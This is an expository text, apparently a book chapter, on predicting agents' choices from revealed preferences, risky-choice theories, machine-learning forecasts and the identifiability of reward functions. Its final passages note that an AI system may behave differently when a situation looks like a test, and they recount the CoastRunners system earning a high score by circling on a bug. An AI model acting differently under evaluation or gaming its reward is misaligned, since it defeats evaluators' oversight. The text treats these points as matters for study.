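Alternatively, the record may be accurate but the agent's choices noisy. In a *random utility model*, each option's value on a given occasion is its fixed utility plus a random shock, and the agent picks the option with the higher total. In the most common version, the *logit* model, the probability of choosing A over B is 1/(1 + e^−(u_A − u_B)), where u_A and u_B are the fixed utilities and e ≈ 2.718. If an agent chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, the utilities in each pair differ by about 2.2. The model then predicts that the agent will choose A over C about 98.8% of the time,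 even if it has never faced that choice.

The logit model allows cycles but predicts how common they should be. An agent with those utilities who answers each of the three questions once will produce a cycle about 2% of the time, while an agent who is indifferent between all three options will do so 25% of the time. So if the cycles are noise, they should mostly involve options that the agent values about equally.

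Like the error terms that economists add to standard utility formulas, these shocks can account for any choices, so researchers usually assume a particular distribution for them. Banzhaf (2026), in *Valuing Policy Characteristics and New Products using a Simple Linear Program*, instead looks for the utilities that explain the choices with the smallest shocks, and proves that these shocks play the same role as the budget adjustments in the efficiency index.

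He applied this to a survey of residents of the southern Appalachians, who chose between plans to restore streams, forests and bird populations damaged by acid rain. About 97% of the choices needed no shock. The average shock was worth about $0.75, compared with about $75 in a standard model that assumes a distribution. However, he forecasts that an average household would pay between $44 and $210 for a given set of improvements, whereas the standard model gives $49. The 97% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often random answers would have needed no shock.

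### Telling noise from a stable cycle

All the models in the last section assume that an ordering lies behind the choices. When someone chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, a researcher can test this assumption by asking the same questions again. The pattern will usually change if the person is a noisy but transitive chooser, and will repeat if they choose intransitively.

The researcher should mix the repeated questions with others, so that people don't answer from memory, and vary the order and presentation of the options, since language models, for example, sometimes change their answers when the order changes. Other conditions should stay the same each time. In the supermarket data, consistency varied with the season, the time of day and price promotions. A shopper who prefers soup to salad every winter and salad to soup every summer appears to violate GARP every year, but an observer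 who treats soup in winter and soup in summer as different goods can easily forecast her choices.

Even if an agent makes each choice in a cycle most of the time, that doesn't prove its preferences are intransitive, because it might switch between several orderings. Suppose it ranks three options from best to worst as ABC, BCA or CAB, each a third of the time. It then chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A two times in three each, although its ranking is transitive on every occasion.

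If an agent is only switching between rankings, its choice rates for the three preferences in a cycle can't add up to more than 2, however often it switches. This is because any single ranking can match at most two of the three preferences. If an agent chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 85% of the time and C over A 90% of the time, the rates add up to 2.65. With enough repetitions to rule out chance, that is good evidence that its preferences run in a cycle.

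Amos Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) reports the best-known experiment on cyclic choices. He used five gambles in which the chance of winning rose in small steps from 7 in 24 to 11 in 24, while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. He expected people to ignore the small difference in chances between neighboring gambles and take the larger prize, but to notice the difference between the first and last gambles and take the better chance. Eight students chose between the gambles in each pair 20 times, and most of them showed the cycle he predicted. But he had picked these eight from a larger group based on their answers in a preliminary session, so the result doesn't show how common such cycles are.

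Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober re-examined Tversky's data in *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), along with data from more than 20 other studies of people and animals. They argued that earlier researchers had used the wrong test, because majority choices can form a cycle even when someone is only switching between transitive rankings. Using a test that allows for switching, they found that many of these studies were consistent with transitive preferences. This weakens the evidence that people's preferences are cyclical, but it doesn't show that people have one stable ranking, which a forecast from a single utility function requires.

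### Cycles that are easy to predict

Suppose an agent compares two options on three attributes and picks whichever wins on more of them. Take A = (3, 1, 2), B = (2, 3, 1) and C = (1, 2, 3). A beats B on the first and third attributes, B beats C on the first and second, and C beats A on the second and third. The agent's choices therefore form a cycle, and it will make the same choices every time it compares these pairs.

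No utility function can represent these preferences, because any ranking of the three options gets at least one of the pairs wrong. But a forecaster who knows the agent's rule can still predict every choice correctly, including choices between options the agent has never seen. Offered (5, 0, 4) or (4, 9, 3), the agent will pick the first option because it wins on the first and third attributes. Someone who adds up the attributes would expect it to pick the second, which totals 16 against 9.

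Transitivity justifies forecasting from a utility function, but behavior can be regular without it. An agent can follow a fixed rule that is not transitive, and a forecaster who learns the rule can predict the agent's choices without ranking the options.

Learning the rule is harder than applying it. The forecaster has to know which attributes the agent compares, and a record of a few choices may fit many rules. The forecaster can also easily mistake this agent for a transitive one. If each attribute orders the options at random and independently of the others, only one in 18 sets of three options produces a cycle. A researcher who tests a few random sets will probably find no cycles, and will then forecast wrongly when a cyclical set comes up.

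### When the menu changes the choice

Suppose someone picks an apple over a pear, but picks the pear when quinces are also available. The first choice reveals a preference for the apple over the pear and the second reveals the opposite, so the two choices form a cycle that no ranking can explain. A researcher who only offers two options at a time will never see this kind of inconsistency, and may predict badly when there are more.

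The attribute-counting agent can behave this way too. Suppose that with more than two options, it counts the attribute comparisons each option wins against all the others and picks the option with the highest total. Between A = (3, 1, 2) and B = (2, 3, 1), it picks A. Now add (1, 2, 0) and (0, 2, 0). B beats both on every attribute, but A beats each on only two, so B's total is 7 and A's is 6. Adding two options that the agent would never choose has reversed its choice, as we could have predicted from the rule. Marketing researchers call such options decoys.

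In a random utility model, adding options to a menu can lower the probability that the agent chooses B, but can't raise it. Whatever the shocks on a given occasion, an option that is best on the longer menu is also best on any shorter menu that includes it. If B's share reliably rises when options are added, the forecaster has to give up this whole family of models as well as the fixed ordering.

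One alternative is to assume that people consider only part of the menu, so their choices reveal preferences only over the options they considered. The shopper might have preferred the pear to the apple all along but noticed it only because of the quinces. For models like this, Chen and colleagues define a loss function that measures how much of each budget the shopper must have ignored for a given utility function to explain her purchases. Using the efficiency index is similar to assuming that she considered only the bundle she bought and bundles costing up to a certain share of her budget.

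Even a forecaster who knows the shopper's preferences perfectly has to predict which options she will consider on a menu she hasn't faced. If she might overlook any combination of options, she could choose any point on the budget line, so the forecast rules nothing out, as with the new purchase in data set B.

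## Forecasting choices between gambles

So far the agent has mostly chosen between things it gets for certain. Someone buying insurance or joining a new company chooses between *gambles*, which are lists of possible outcomes with their probabilities. A forecaster who knows only how a person ranks the outcomes can say little about these choices, as with the apple, pear and quince in the first section. Independence, the condition about mixing gambles, lets the forecaster predict most of what the ranking leaves open.

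### One measurement for many gambles

Suppose the outcomes are A (the best), B and C (the worst). The scale of utility is arbitrary, so the forecaster can give A a utility of 1 and C a utility of 0. To find the utility of B, the forecaster offers the person a choice between B for certain and a gamble that gives A with some probability and C otherwise, and varies the probability until she is indifferent. If she is indifferent when the chance of A is 60%, the gamble's expected utility is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, so B has a utility of 0.6.

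The forecaster can now predict her choice between any two gambles over A, B and C. Suppose she must choose between a 50% chance of B and a 35% chance of A, with C as the outcome if she loses. The chance of B is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 and the chance of A is worth 0.35, so she will take the chance of A.

We can reach the same prediction without utilities. She is indifferent between B and a 60% chance of A. By independence, she is still indifferent if we replace each option with a coin toss between it and C, so she is indifferent between a 50% chance of B and a 30% chance of A. A 35% chance of A is better than a 30% chance, so it is also better than a 50% chance of B.

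Without independence, we couldn't infer this choice from her earlier answer. The gamble on B gives her a better chance of avoiding C, but only the other gamble could give her A, so neither is better in every respect.

The measurement doesn't have to be exact. If the forecaster knows only that she becomes indifferent somewhere between 55% and 65%, the 50% chance of B is worth between 0.275 and 0.325, which is still less than 0.35. But the forecaster could not predict whether she would prefer that chance of B to a 31% chance of A. With ten outcomes, eight such measurements are enough to value every gamble over them, because the best and worst outcomes set the ends of the scale.

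The *probability triangle*, a diagram used by economists, shows why one number can predict so many choices. It plots each gamble as a point, with the probability of C on the horizontal axis and the probability of A on the vertical axis. The remaining probability is that of B. The bottom left corner is B for certain, the top corner is A for certain, and the bottom right corner is C for certain. Indifference curves slope upward because the person needs a higher chance of A to make up for a higher chance of C.

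Independence makes these curves straight and parallel. If a person is indifferent between two gambles, she is also indifferent between either of them and any mixture of the two, and these mixtures lie on the straight line between them. Mixing both gambles with C in the same proportion gives a shorter line parallel to the first, and she is indifferent along that line too. All the curves therefore have the same slope, so forecasters need to measure it only once. In the example, the line from B to the 60% chance of A goes 40 points to the right and 60 points up, so its slope is 1.5. Wherever she starts, she will accept one more percentage point of C in return for 1.5 more points of A. Without independence, the slope can vary across the triangle, and forecasters have to measure it in each region where they need a prediction.

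### A forecast that fails

In *Prospect Theory* (1979), the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky asked 95 people to imagine choosing between 3,000 Israeli pounds for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000. Eighty percent of them took the sure amount. If 4,000 has a utility of 1 and nothing has a utility of 0, this choice implies that 3,000 has a utility above 0.8. A 25% chance of 3,000 is then worth more than 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, which is the value of a 20% chance of 4,000. Expected utility therefore predicts that anyone who took the sure 3,000 will also prefer the 25% chance of 3,000 to the 20% chance of 4,000. But 65% of the 95 chose the 20% chance of 4,000, so at least 45% must have made the pair of choices that the theory rules out.

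Economists call this the *common-ratio effect*, because dividing both chances of winning by four keeps their ratio the same. Noise doesn't explain it. Dividing the chances by four also divides the difference in expected utility by four, so noisy choosers should come closer to an even split. If everyone had the same utilities and chose according to the logit model from the previous section, this could shrink a majority but not reverse it, and an 80% majority for the sure amount would become a majority of about 59% for the 25% chance of 3,000.

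In the probability triangle, with 4,000 as A, 3,000 as B and nothing as C, each pair of options lies on a line with a slope of 4. People who prefer the sure 3,000 must have indifference curves steeper than that near corner B. People who prefer the 20% chance of 4,000 must have flatter ones near corner C. A forecaster who had measured utilities using only low chances of winning would have correctly predicted the choice between the two low-probability gambles but not the choice involving certainty.

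### Theories that drop independence

The most common repair changes how probabilities count. In *rank-dependent utility*, a function w converts probabilities into decision weights. If a gamble has two outcomes, the better one gets the weight w(p), where p is its probability, and the worse one gets 1 − w(p). Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, use the formula

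w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

A person with a γ below 1 is less sensitive to differences between middling probabilities, and a person with a higher δ is more optimistic about winning. If γ and δ are both 1, w(p) equals p and the theory reduces to expected utility.

Suppose δ is 1, γ is 0.5, and utility is the amount of money. Then w(0.8) is about 0.667, so an 80% chance of 4,000 is worth about 2,667 and the sure 3,000 is better. For the less likely prizes, w(0.2) is about 0.333 and w(0.25) is about 0.366, so the 20% chance of 4,000 is worth about 1,333 and the 25% chance of 3,000 about 1,098. Setting one extra number, γ, is enough to produce both majority choices.

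With more than two outcomes, the weights depend on the outcomes' ranks. The best outcome's weight is w of its probability. Each lower outcome's weight is the increase in w when its probability is added to the total probability of all better outcomes. The simpler method, weighting each probability separately, can predict that people will choose a plainly worse gamble. With the numbers above, it gives a value of 67 for a 20% chance of 101 plus a 20% chance of 100, but only 45 for a 40% chance of 101. Weighting by rank gives 45.3 and 45.4, which is the right order.

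Tversky and Kahneman (1992) proposed *cumulative prospect theory*, which combines this weighting by rank with their earlier idea that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a starting point. The value function is concave for gains, convex for losses, and steeper for losses than for gains. For gambles over money, a forecaster using expected utility might estimate one number, for how quickly the value of extra money falls. Rank-dependent utility adds one or two numbers for w. Cumulative prospect theory can add separate curvature and weights for gains and losses, and a number for how much more losses count than gains.

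Each parameter added to a model makes it harder to forecast new choices from a few observed ones. Suppose we know only that someone took the sure 3,000. She may weigh probabilities accurately but get little extra value from the last 1,000, in which case she will take the 25% chance of 3,000. Or she may value money in proportion to its amount and have a γ of 0.5, in which case she will take the 20% chance of 4,000. Rank-dependent utility therefore makes no prediction until we have seen more of her choices, whereas expected utility made a definite prediction that was wrong for many people.

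### Which of these theories can a forecaster learn?

Basu and Echenique (2020), in *On the falsifiability and learnability of decision theories*, calculate how much data such theories need when nobody states the odds, as with a bet on tomorrow's weather. Each option pays some amount in each *state of the world*, such as rain, cloud or sun, and the forecaster sees which of two options the person picks. They compare the theories by their Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, a measure of flexibility that is 99 for an ordering of 100 outcomes.

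| Theory | How the person treats the unknown odds | VC dimension with n states | With ten states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | Gives each state a probability | n | 10 |
| Choquet expected utility | Gives sets of states weights that needn't add up as probabilities do | At least the number of ways to choose half the states | At least 252 |
| Max–min expected utility | Considers several sets of probabilities and judges each option by the worst | Infinite with three or more states | Infinite |

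Choquet expected utility is the counterpart of rank-dependent utility for unknown odds. The number of choices needed for reliable predictions grows in proportion to the VC dimension. With ten states, and ignoring constant factors, a forecaster who wants at most a 10% chance that more than 10% of predictions are wrong needs about 120 choices for expected utility and at least 2,500 for Choquet expected utility. With 20 states, the VC dimension of Choquet expected utility exceeds 180,000. For max–min expected utility with three or more states, no number of choices guarantees good predictions.

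These figures assume that people value money in proportion to its amount, so the forecaster only has to learn how they treat the odds. Letting the utility of money vary would raise all three dimensions. Restricting beliefs to a particular formula usually lowers the dimensions, though Basu and Echenique warn that the number of parameters isn't a reliable guide, because some one-parameter theories have infinite dimension. As with budgets, a forecaster who knows or controls which questions the person will face may do much better.

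Their method extends to gambles with known odds, where it shows how much independence contributes. The class of all complete and transitive preferences over gambles has an infinite dimension, because a researcher can ask any number of questions that share no options, and any answers to them are consistent with transitivity. Adding independence and continuity, so that the person maximizes expected utility, reduces the dimension to nine for gambles over ten outcomes, the same as for an ordering of the ten outcomes alone. By this measure, independence extends the ordering to infinitely many gambles without making it harder to learn.

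Researchers have rarely been able to calculate such figures for the theories they use. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) notes that the VC dimension is known for very few economic models. Most of the evidence on how well the theories forecast comes from fitting them to some real choices and testing them on others.

### Accuracy on thousands of gambles

In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) collected choices on 9,831 pairs of gambles, more than 30 times as many as the largest earlier data set. Each participant received the payoff from one of their choices, picked at random. The researchers used neural networks to search for the best version of each theory. For expected utility, the network could learn any utility function but had to average the utilities using the stated probabilities.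 For prospect theory, it could also learn any function for weighting the probabilities. They then tested the fitted theories on roughly 1,000 pairs that the networks had not been trained on.

| Model | Pairs on which it predicted the more popular gamble |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, any utility function | 81.41% |
| Prospect theory, any utility and weighting functions | 82.33% |
| Mixture of theories | 84.15% |
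| Neural network with no theory built in | 84.81% |

Expected utility was only 3.4 percentage points behind the network with no theory, despite assuming independence. Kahneman and Tversky had looked for pairs of gambles on which expected utility would fail, but in a broad sample, one gamble is often so much better than the other that bent indifference curves would not change the prediction. This fits Gauthier and colleagues' earlier argument that experiments may often reject expected utility because of very small departures from it.

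The 3.4 points are still about a fifth of expected utility's errors. Dropping independence while still valuing each gamble separately improved predictions more than moving from expected utility to prospect theory did. Letting a gamble's value depend on the other gamble in the pair improved them most. Such a model can predict cycles, which no model that gives each gamble a fixed value can do.

The mixture of theories, a much more restricted model, achieves most of the improvement. It has two utility functions, one of which weighs losses more heavily than gains, and two probability weighting functions, one of which overweights small probabilities. Two small networks take both gambles as input and determine how to blend these functions. If every outcome of one gamble is better than every outcome of the other, the model instead predicts a fixed rate of choosing the worse one.

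These percentages describe the choices of groups. When Peterson and colleagues adjusted the mixture to individual participants, its average squared error on choices held out for testing was 0.058, compared with 0.063 for the best standard formula of prospect theory. The adjusted mixture started from the choices of everyone in the experiment, data that a forecaster dealing with one new person may not have.

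### When data are scarce

The network needed the large data set to predict best. With only as many gambles as earlier experiments used, theories that researchers had devised by hand tended to predict better than the machine-learning models, but this reversed as the number of gambles grew. Similarly, the cumulative version of prospect theory predicted better than the other version with little data and slightly worse with more.

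A short calculation shows why. A model's error has a systematic part, which comes from assuming something false and doesn't shrink with more data, and a part that comes from estimating its numbers on a limited record. In the simplest case, estimating k numbers from n gambles gives an average squared error of about

b² + kσ²/n,

where b is the typical systematic error and σ is the typical noise in each observation. Suppose the noise is 10 percentage points. Compare a theory that has two numbers to estimate and is typically off by 5 points with a flexible model that has 100 numbers and no systematic error. The theory predicts better until the record contains about 390 gambles.

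A public competition tested this on a smaller dataset. In *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019) gave competitors data on 210 choice problems and asked them to predict how often people would choose each option in 60 new ones. Some problems did not state the odds, and after the first few rounds participants saw the results of their earlier choices. Only one of the 20 entries used no behavioral theory, and it finished sixteenth.

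Plonsky and colleagues express each model's accuracy as a number of people. A score of 15 means you would have to watch 15 people face a problem before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model did. The winner scored 23.7, the best entry without machine learning scored 22.7, and the entry without theory scored 15.2.

The theory that helped most was BEAST (best estimate and sampling tools), rather than expected utility or prospect theory. All seven entries that combined machine learning with behavioral theory used BEAST or a close variant. It assumes that people respond to expected value but also mentally sample possible results, partly in a biased way, and tend to avoid options they would often regret. On 48 new problems with known odds and no feedback, BEAST scored 15.2. Cumulative prospect theory scored 7.2 when the researchers allowed for noisy choices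 and about 1, little better than asking one person, when they didn't. BEAST's lead may be partly due to its additional training data, which included choices with feedback and with hidden odds.

Machine learning improved on every theory in this comparison when it took the theory's prediction as one of its inputs, but it improved little on theories that predicted poorly on their own. Adding machine learning raised BEAST's score from 15.2 to 16.8 and cumulative prospect theory's only from 7.2 to 7.6.

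Researchers can also use a theory to supply the data that a flexible model lacks. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) first trained some of its models on 20,000 artificial choices labeled by BEAST. In Peterson and colleagues' much larger data set, the unconstrained network overtook BEAST, as we would expect from the calculation above for a theory with some systematic error.

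### New people and new gambles

All these tests drew the new gambles from the same source as the old ones. Andrews and colleagues tested what happens when the sources differ. They gathered data on 44 groups of participants from 14 published papers. The participants had stated the *certainty equivalent* of various gambles, which is the sure amount they considered exactly as good as the gamble. Andrews and colleagues compared expected utility and cumulative prospect theory with two flexible methods, a random forest (which averages the predictions of many decision trees) and kernel regression (which relies mostly on the most similar past gambles).

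Within a group, the flexible methods had the lower error in 38 of the 44 cases, but the margin was small. On average, expected utility with one parameter for curvature had an error 21% higher than the random forest's. Replacing that parameter with γ, so that value was linear in money but probabilities were weighted, reduced the gap to 12%. Cumulative prospect theory with four parameters came within 6% of the random forest's error.

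The researchers then estimated each model on one group and used it to predict another. They divided its error by the lowest error that any of the methods achieved when fitted directly to the new group, so a score of 1 means the model predicted as well as the best of those methods. The middle 90% of scores ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for cumulative prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. Both models sometimes transferred almost perfectly, but the random forest did much worse in its bad cases. Estimating the models on three groups instead of one narrowed the difference.

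Andrews and colleagues found that changing the gambles hurt the flexible models, such as the random forest, more than the economic ones. Learning the quirks of particular people wasn't the random forest's main problem, since changing the people hurt all the models about equally. Thirty of the groups came from a study in 30 countries that used nearly the same 27 gambles everywhere. When the researchers repeated the test on those groups alone, the errors of the economic and flexible models covered almost identical ranges.

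They illustrate this with a group that values a 50% chance of 10 at 3. Expected utility and a decision tree can both fit that value exactly. Now suppose a new group is offered a gamble with a 10% chance of paying 20 and that otherwise pays 10, and values it at 11. Expected utility predicts just under 11. The tree was fit only to the value 3, so it predicts 3, even though the gamble pays at least 10.

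The same thing happened in the real data. Three of the groups had answered questions that varied only the probabilities, not the prizes. When the researchers trained the models on one of these groups, the random forest's error averaged about 5.5 times that of cumulative prospect theory, compared with about 1.4 times for the other training groups. More data from those three groups would not have helped, because it would still have contained no information about other prizes.

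A simple theory that is somewhat wrong can therefore forecast better when there are few observations, or when the new gambles lie outside the range of the old ones. In the second case, it must be roughly right about how the two ranges are related. Expected utility assumes that people weigh a prize the same way whether it is certain or unlikely, but Kahneman and Tversky's participants did not. A forecaster who has measured utilities from sure amounts and needs to predict choices between long shots should first ask a few questions about long shots, and estimate γ if the answers don't match the predictions from those utilities.

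## What choices alone cannot settle

Even if a forecaster has unlimited data on an agent's choices, and those choices always satisfy GARP and independence, several explanations may fit them equally well. Economists say that data *identify* an explanation if it is the only one under consideration that fits. When data fail to identify an explanation, more data of the same kind won't help, so the forecaster needs a different kind of observation or an assumption.

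### Outcomes that never came up

Ann and Ben each buy supplies for a firm. Both count each day of delay as $50 added to the price, and choose the offer with the lowest total. They have made identical choices from thousands of offers, including gambles over late deliveries. Ben also values a personal kickback as much as an equal saving for the firm, while Ann gives kickbacks no weight, but no supplier has ever offered either of them one.

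Then one supplier offers delivery in two days for $1,000, and another offers the same for $1,100 with a $500 kickback. Ann compares totals of $1,100 and $1,200 and takes the cheaper offer. Ben subtracts the $500 kickback from the second total and takes the second offer.

Both of them satisfy every axiom, and one utility function fits both records perfectly. Independence doesn't help, because it extends a ranking only to gambles over outcomes that the forecaster has already measured. One question about a kickback would have told them apart. If Ben had refused this kickback, we would know that he values a dollar of kickback at less than 20 cents of the firm's money. But the forecaster has to think of asking, and often nobody can safely offer the outcomes that worry the forecaster most.

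Even if the observed choices include every outcome, a ranking of the outcomes doesn't determine choices between risky options, as with the apple, pear and quince in the first section. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) gives two reward functions that fit the same error-free comparisons, however many there are, but imply different best actions when one action is risky.

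### Unknown beliefs

An emergency doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient for a heart attack before she knows whether the patient is having one. If the probability of a heart attack is p, the expected harm of treating is (1 − p) times the harm of an unnecessary treatment, and the expected harm of not treating is p times the harm of a missed heart attack. She should treat when p is above a threshold that depends only on the ratio of the two harms. If her threshold is 20%, she must consider a missed heart attack four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

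This calculation assumes that she judges the probabilities correctly. Suppose a second doctor overestimates them, so that she thinks a patient with a 20% probability has a 40% one. If she also starts treating at a true probability of 20%, she makes the same decisions as the first doctor. But her threshold is 40% by her own estimates, so she considers a missed heart attack only 1.5 times as bad as unnecessary treatment. If the hospital installs a screen that displays accurate probabilities, and both doctors trust it, the first doctor will treat a patient at 30% and the second won't, a difference we couldn't have predicted from their past decisions.

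Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, study what an observer can learn from a doctor's decisions when both know the probabilities. If every patient obviously is or isn't having a heart attack, all doctors make the same decisions, however they weigh a missed heart attack against unnecessary treatment, so the observer learns nothing about their preferences. Uncertain cases reveal the threshold, the probability above which a doctor treats. Finding it to within ε takes on the order of 1/(dε) decisions, where d measures how common cases near the threshold are. If the patients' probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, d is 1, and about 100 decisions give the threshold to within one percentage point, ignoring a constant factor. If cases near the threshold are a tenth as common, it takes about 1,000.

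The method can be extended to doctors who ignore some of the information in front of them, and under a further condition it works even when the observer doesn't know which information they ignore. But it needs the right probabilities. For the doctor who overestimates the risk, it would imply that she considers a missed heart attack four times as bad, when the true figure is 1.5.

### Preferences and mistakes

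A graduate student starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expecting it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, point out that what we infer about her preferences depends on what mistake we think she made. If we think she underestimated the work, we infer that she wanted to finish on time. If we instead think she gives too much weight to the near future, we might infer that she enjoys writing late at night. Only the first explanation predicts that she will start earlier next time if she gets a realistic estimate.

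Computer scientists call the problem of inferring an agent's goals from its behavior *inverse reinforcement learning*. The observer watches the agent act over many steps and looks for a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each step, that would explain the agent's actions. The observer also needs a model of how the agent turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this process the agent's *planner*, which includes all of the agent's skills and mistakes.

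Armstrong and Mindermann prove that without any assumption about the planner, we can learn nothing about an agent's reward function from its behavior. Any reward function fits the behavior if we pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and always acts as the agent did. Scientists normally rule out explanations like this by preferring simpler ones, so they ask whether that would work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. The following pairs all reproduce the agent's behavior exactly.

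| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Does what the agent did, whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the agent did, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the agent did, 0 for anything else |
| The true planner, but acting on the reverse of any reward it receives | The reverse of the true reward |

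The planners and rewards in the first three rows are absurd, but they are close to the simplest possible. Any program that describes a planner and a reward can compute the agent's behavior by running the planner on the reward, and a few more lines of code turn that behavior into any of these three pairs. The last pair is the true explanation with two minus signs added, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish an agent that pursues a goal well from one that pursues the opposite goal badly.

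Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a reasonable explanation of human behavior is much more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. This argument is weaker, and they present it as a conjecture. If something like a planner and a reward produces people's behavior, the shortest program for that behavior may have to include them, which would make the reasonable explanation about as simple as any other. The reversed explanation would still be equally simple.

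A forecaster who only wants to predict the agent in the situations already covered doesn't need to know which pair in the table is right, because they all predict the same actions. It matters which pair is right to someone who wants to act on the agent's behalf or predict what will happen when its mistakes are corrected. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a result that if an assistant knows nothing about a person's reward function, then whatever it does, there is some reward function under which it loses at least half as much as the worst possible assistant could. Watching the person in more environments doesn't necessarily solve the problem.

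Shah and colleagues accept the theorem and look for the weakest assumptions that avoid its conclusion. They assume that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This still allows the reversed explanation, so they also assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the observer knows what the person wanted in some of the tasks. They tested the idea on simulated agents that moved around a grid with good and bad locations. Some agents were overconfident, for example, and others looked only a few steps ahead. They trained a neural network to plan as an agent did, then searched for the rewards that would make the network reproduce the agent's behavior.

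Learning the planner could give better estimates of the rewards than assuming the wrong planner. But the neural network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and the loss from this was larger than the gain from learning the agent's biases. The experiment dates from 2019, so better networks may have reduced that loss. The assumptions are still needed, because nobody can check whether a person is close to optimal without already knowing what the person wants.

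An observer who knows that an agent has a particular bias can sometimes learn more about its preferences than if the agent were perfectly rational. In *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent moves away from a dangerous hole whatever rewards are near it. An over-optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer learns which one it values more.

### Reward functions that behavior can't tell apart

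In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out which reward functions would still fit unlimited data if the observer had the right model of the agent's planning. Two kinds of change to a reward function do not affect behavior in a fixed environment.

One way to change rewards without changing choices is to move reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the average the same. Suppose a commuter who takes the bus gets a seat half the time. If a seat is worth 4 to her and standing is worth 0, the bus is worth 2 on average. If a seat is worth 1 and standing is worth 3, the average is still 2, so she takes the bus just as often, even though she now prefers to stand.

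The other way to change an agent's rewards without changing its choices is to add a reward when it enters a situation and subtract an offsetting amount when it leaves. If the agent discounts the future by 10% per step, a reward of 90 on arrival exactly offsets a penalty of 100 one step later. Computer scientists call this *potential shaping*.

The table shows what each kind of data cannot settle. In the rows marked "logit", the agent's errors follow the formula from the section on cycles, so it errs more often when the options are close in value.

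| Unlimited data on | Reward functions that still fit |
|---|---|
| Perfectly optimal behavior | Any with the same best actions |
| Behavior with logit errors | Those that differ only by the two changes above |
| Error-free comparisons between stretches of behavior | Depends on the environment: at least all positive multiples of the true reward, and at most any that keep the order of the rewards and leave zero at zero |
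| Comparisons with logit errors between stretches of behavior | Those that differ only for steps that can't happen |

Comparisons with errors narrow the possibilities more than error-free ones, because the error rate shows how much better one option is as well as which is better. Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends on the errors following the logit formula and on seeing each comparison often enough to measure its error rate.

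Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the ambiguity left by behavior with logit errors is harmless if the environment stays the same, because all the reward functions that still fit rank every possible way of behaving in the same order. This guarantee no longer holds if the environment changes. Suppose the bus company adds buses and the chance of a seat rises from 50% to 90%. The bus is now worth 3.6 to the commuter under the first set of rewards and 1.2 under the second. If walking is worth 2.5, the first set predicts that she will take the bus and the second predicts that she will walk.

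Skalse and Abate prove that even the smallest change in the environment can have this effect. If the probabilities differ in any situation, some of the reward functions that still fit are as far apart in the new environment as their measure of distance allows. For example, suppose a seat is worth 1,002 and standing −998. The average is still 2 when the chance of a seat is 50%, but it rises to 22 when the chance is 51%. If we swap the two values, it falls to −18 instead. Changing how much the agent discounts the future has the same effect. An agent that discounts by 20% per step would treat the charge of 100 as only 80, so it would gain 10 from visiting a situation that is worth nothing in itself.

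These are worst cases. Nobody would think that a commuter values a seat at 1,002 and standing at −998, and an observer who limits the size of rewards will make more sensible forecasts. The problem of moving reward between results also disappears if the observer assumes that rewards depend only on the situation and the action, not on the result. The observer can also collect data from more than one environment. If the bus is worth 2 to the commuter when she gets a seat half the time and 3.6 when she gets one 90% of the time, then a seat must be worth 4 and standing 0.

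Skalse and Abate also ask how wrong the observer's model of the agent's errors can be. An observer who assumes logit errors will still find the agent's best behavior if the agent takes the best actions most often and every other action sometimes. To recover the agent's full ranking of ways to behave, that observer can be wrong only about how noisy the agent is. If the observer instead assumes that the agent is perfectly optimal, the inference is not robust to any error in that assumption.

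### What counts as the same option

Suppose a dinner guest takes the smaller slice of cake when the host is watching and the larger one when she is alone. Her choices contradict each other unless the observer treats being watched as part of the option, just as soup in winter and soup in summer can count as different options. Her choices then satisfy every axiom of revealed preference.

A forecaster can always remove a contradiction by including the date in the description of every option. No option then appears twice, so nobody can violate the axioms. But past choices also provide no evidence about future ones. To make a prediction, the forecaster has to treat some occasions as the same, which means assuming that the agent doesn't care about the differences between them.

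The choices can show that this assumption is wrong only if the record includes meals the guest eats alone as well as meals eaten in front of an observer. If an observer watches every meal, the guest will take only small slices, the record will fit a simple ranking of small over large, and the forecast for a meal alone will be wrong. Meals eaten alone are hard to record because recording a choice means observing it. A hidden camera would work, since what matters is whether the guest thinks someone is watching.

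Evaluators of an AI system have the same difficulty if the system behaves differently when its situation looks like a test. They can vary how much the situation resembles a test and see whether the choices change. If the choices stay the same, the system probably doesn't respond to the clues they varied, though it may respond to others. They can't test every combination, because even 20 yes-or-no details make more than a million contexts.

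### Options the forecaster hasn't thought of

All the forecasts so far assumed that the observer knew what the agent could choose from. In an early case that Armstrong and Mindermann mention, an AI system playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners found a bug that let it get a high score by crashing around in circles instead of finishing the course. The system's trainers didn't need to infer its reward function, because they had set it themselves. But they failed to predict its behavior because they didn't know this option existed.

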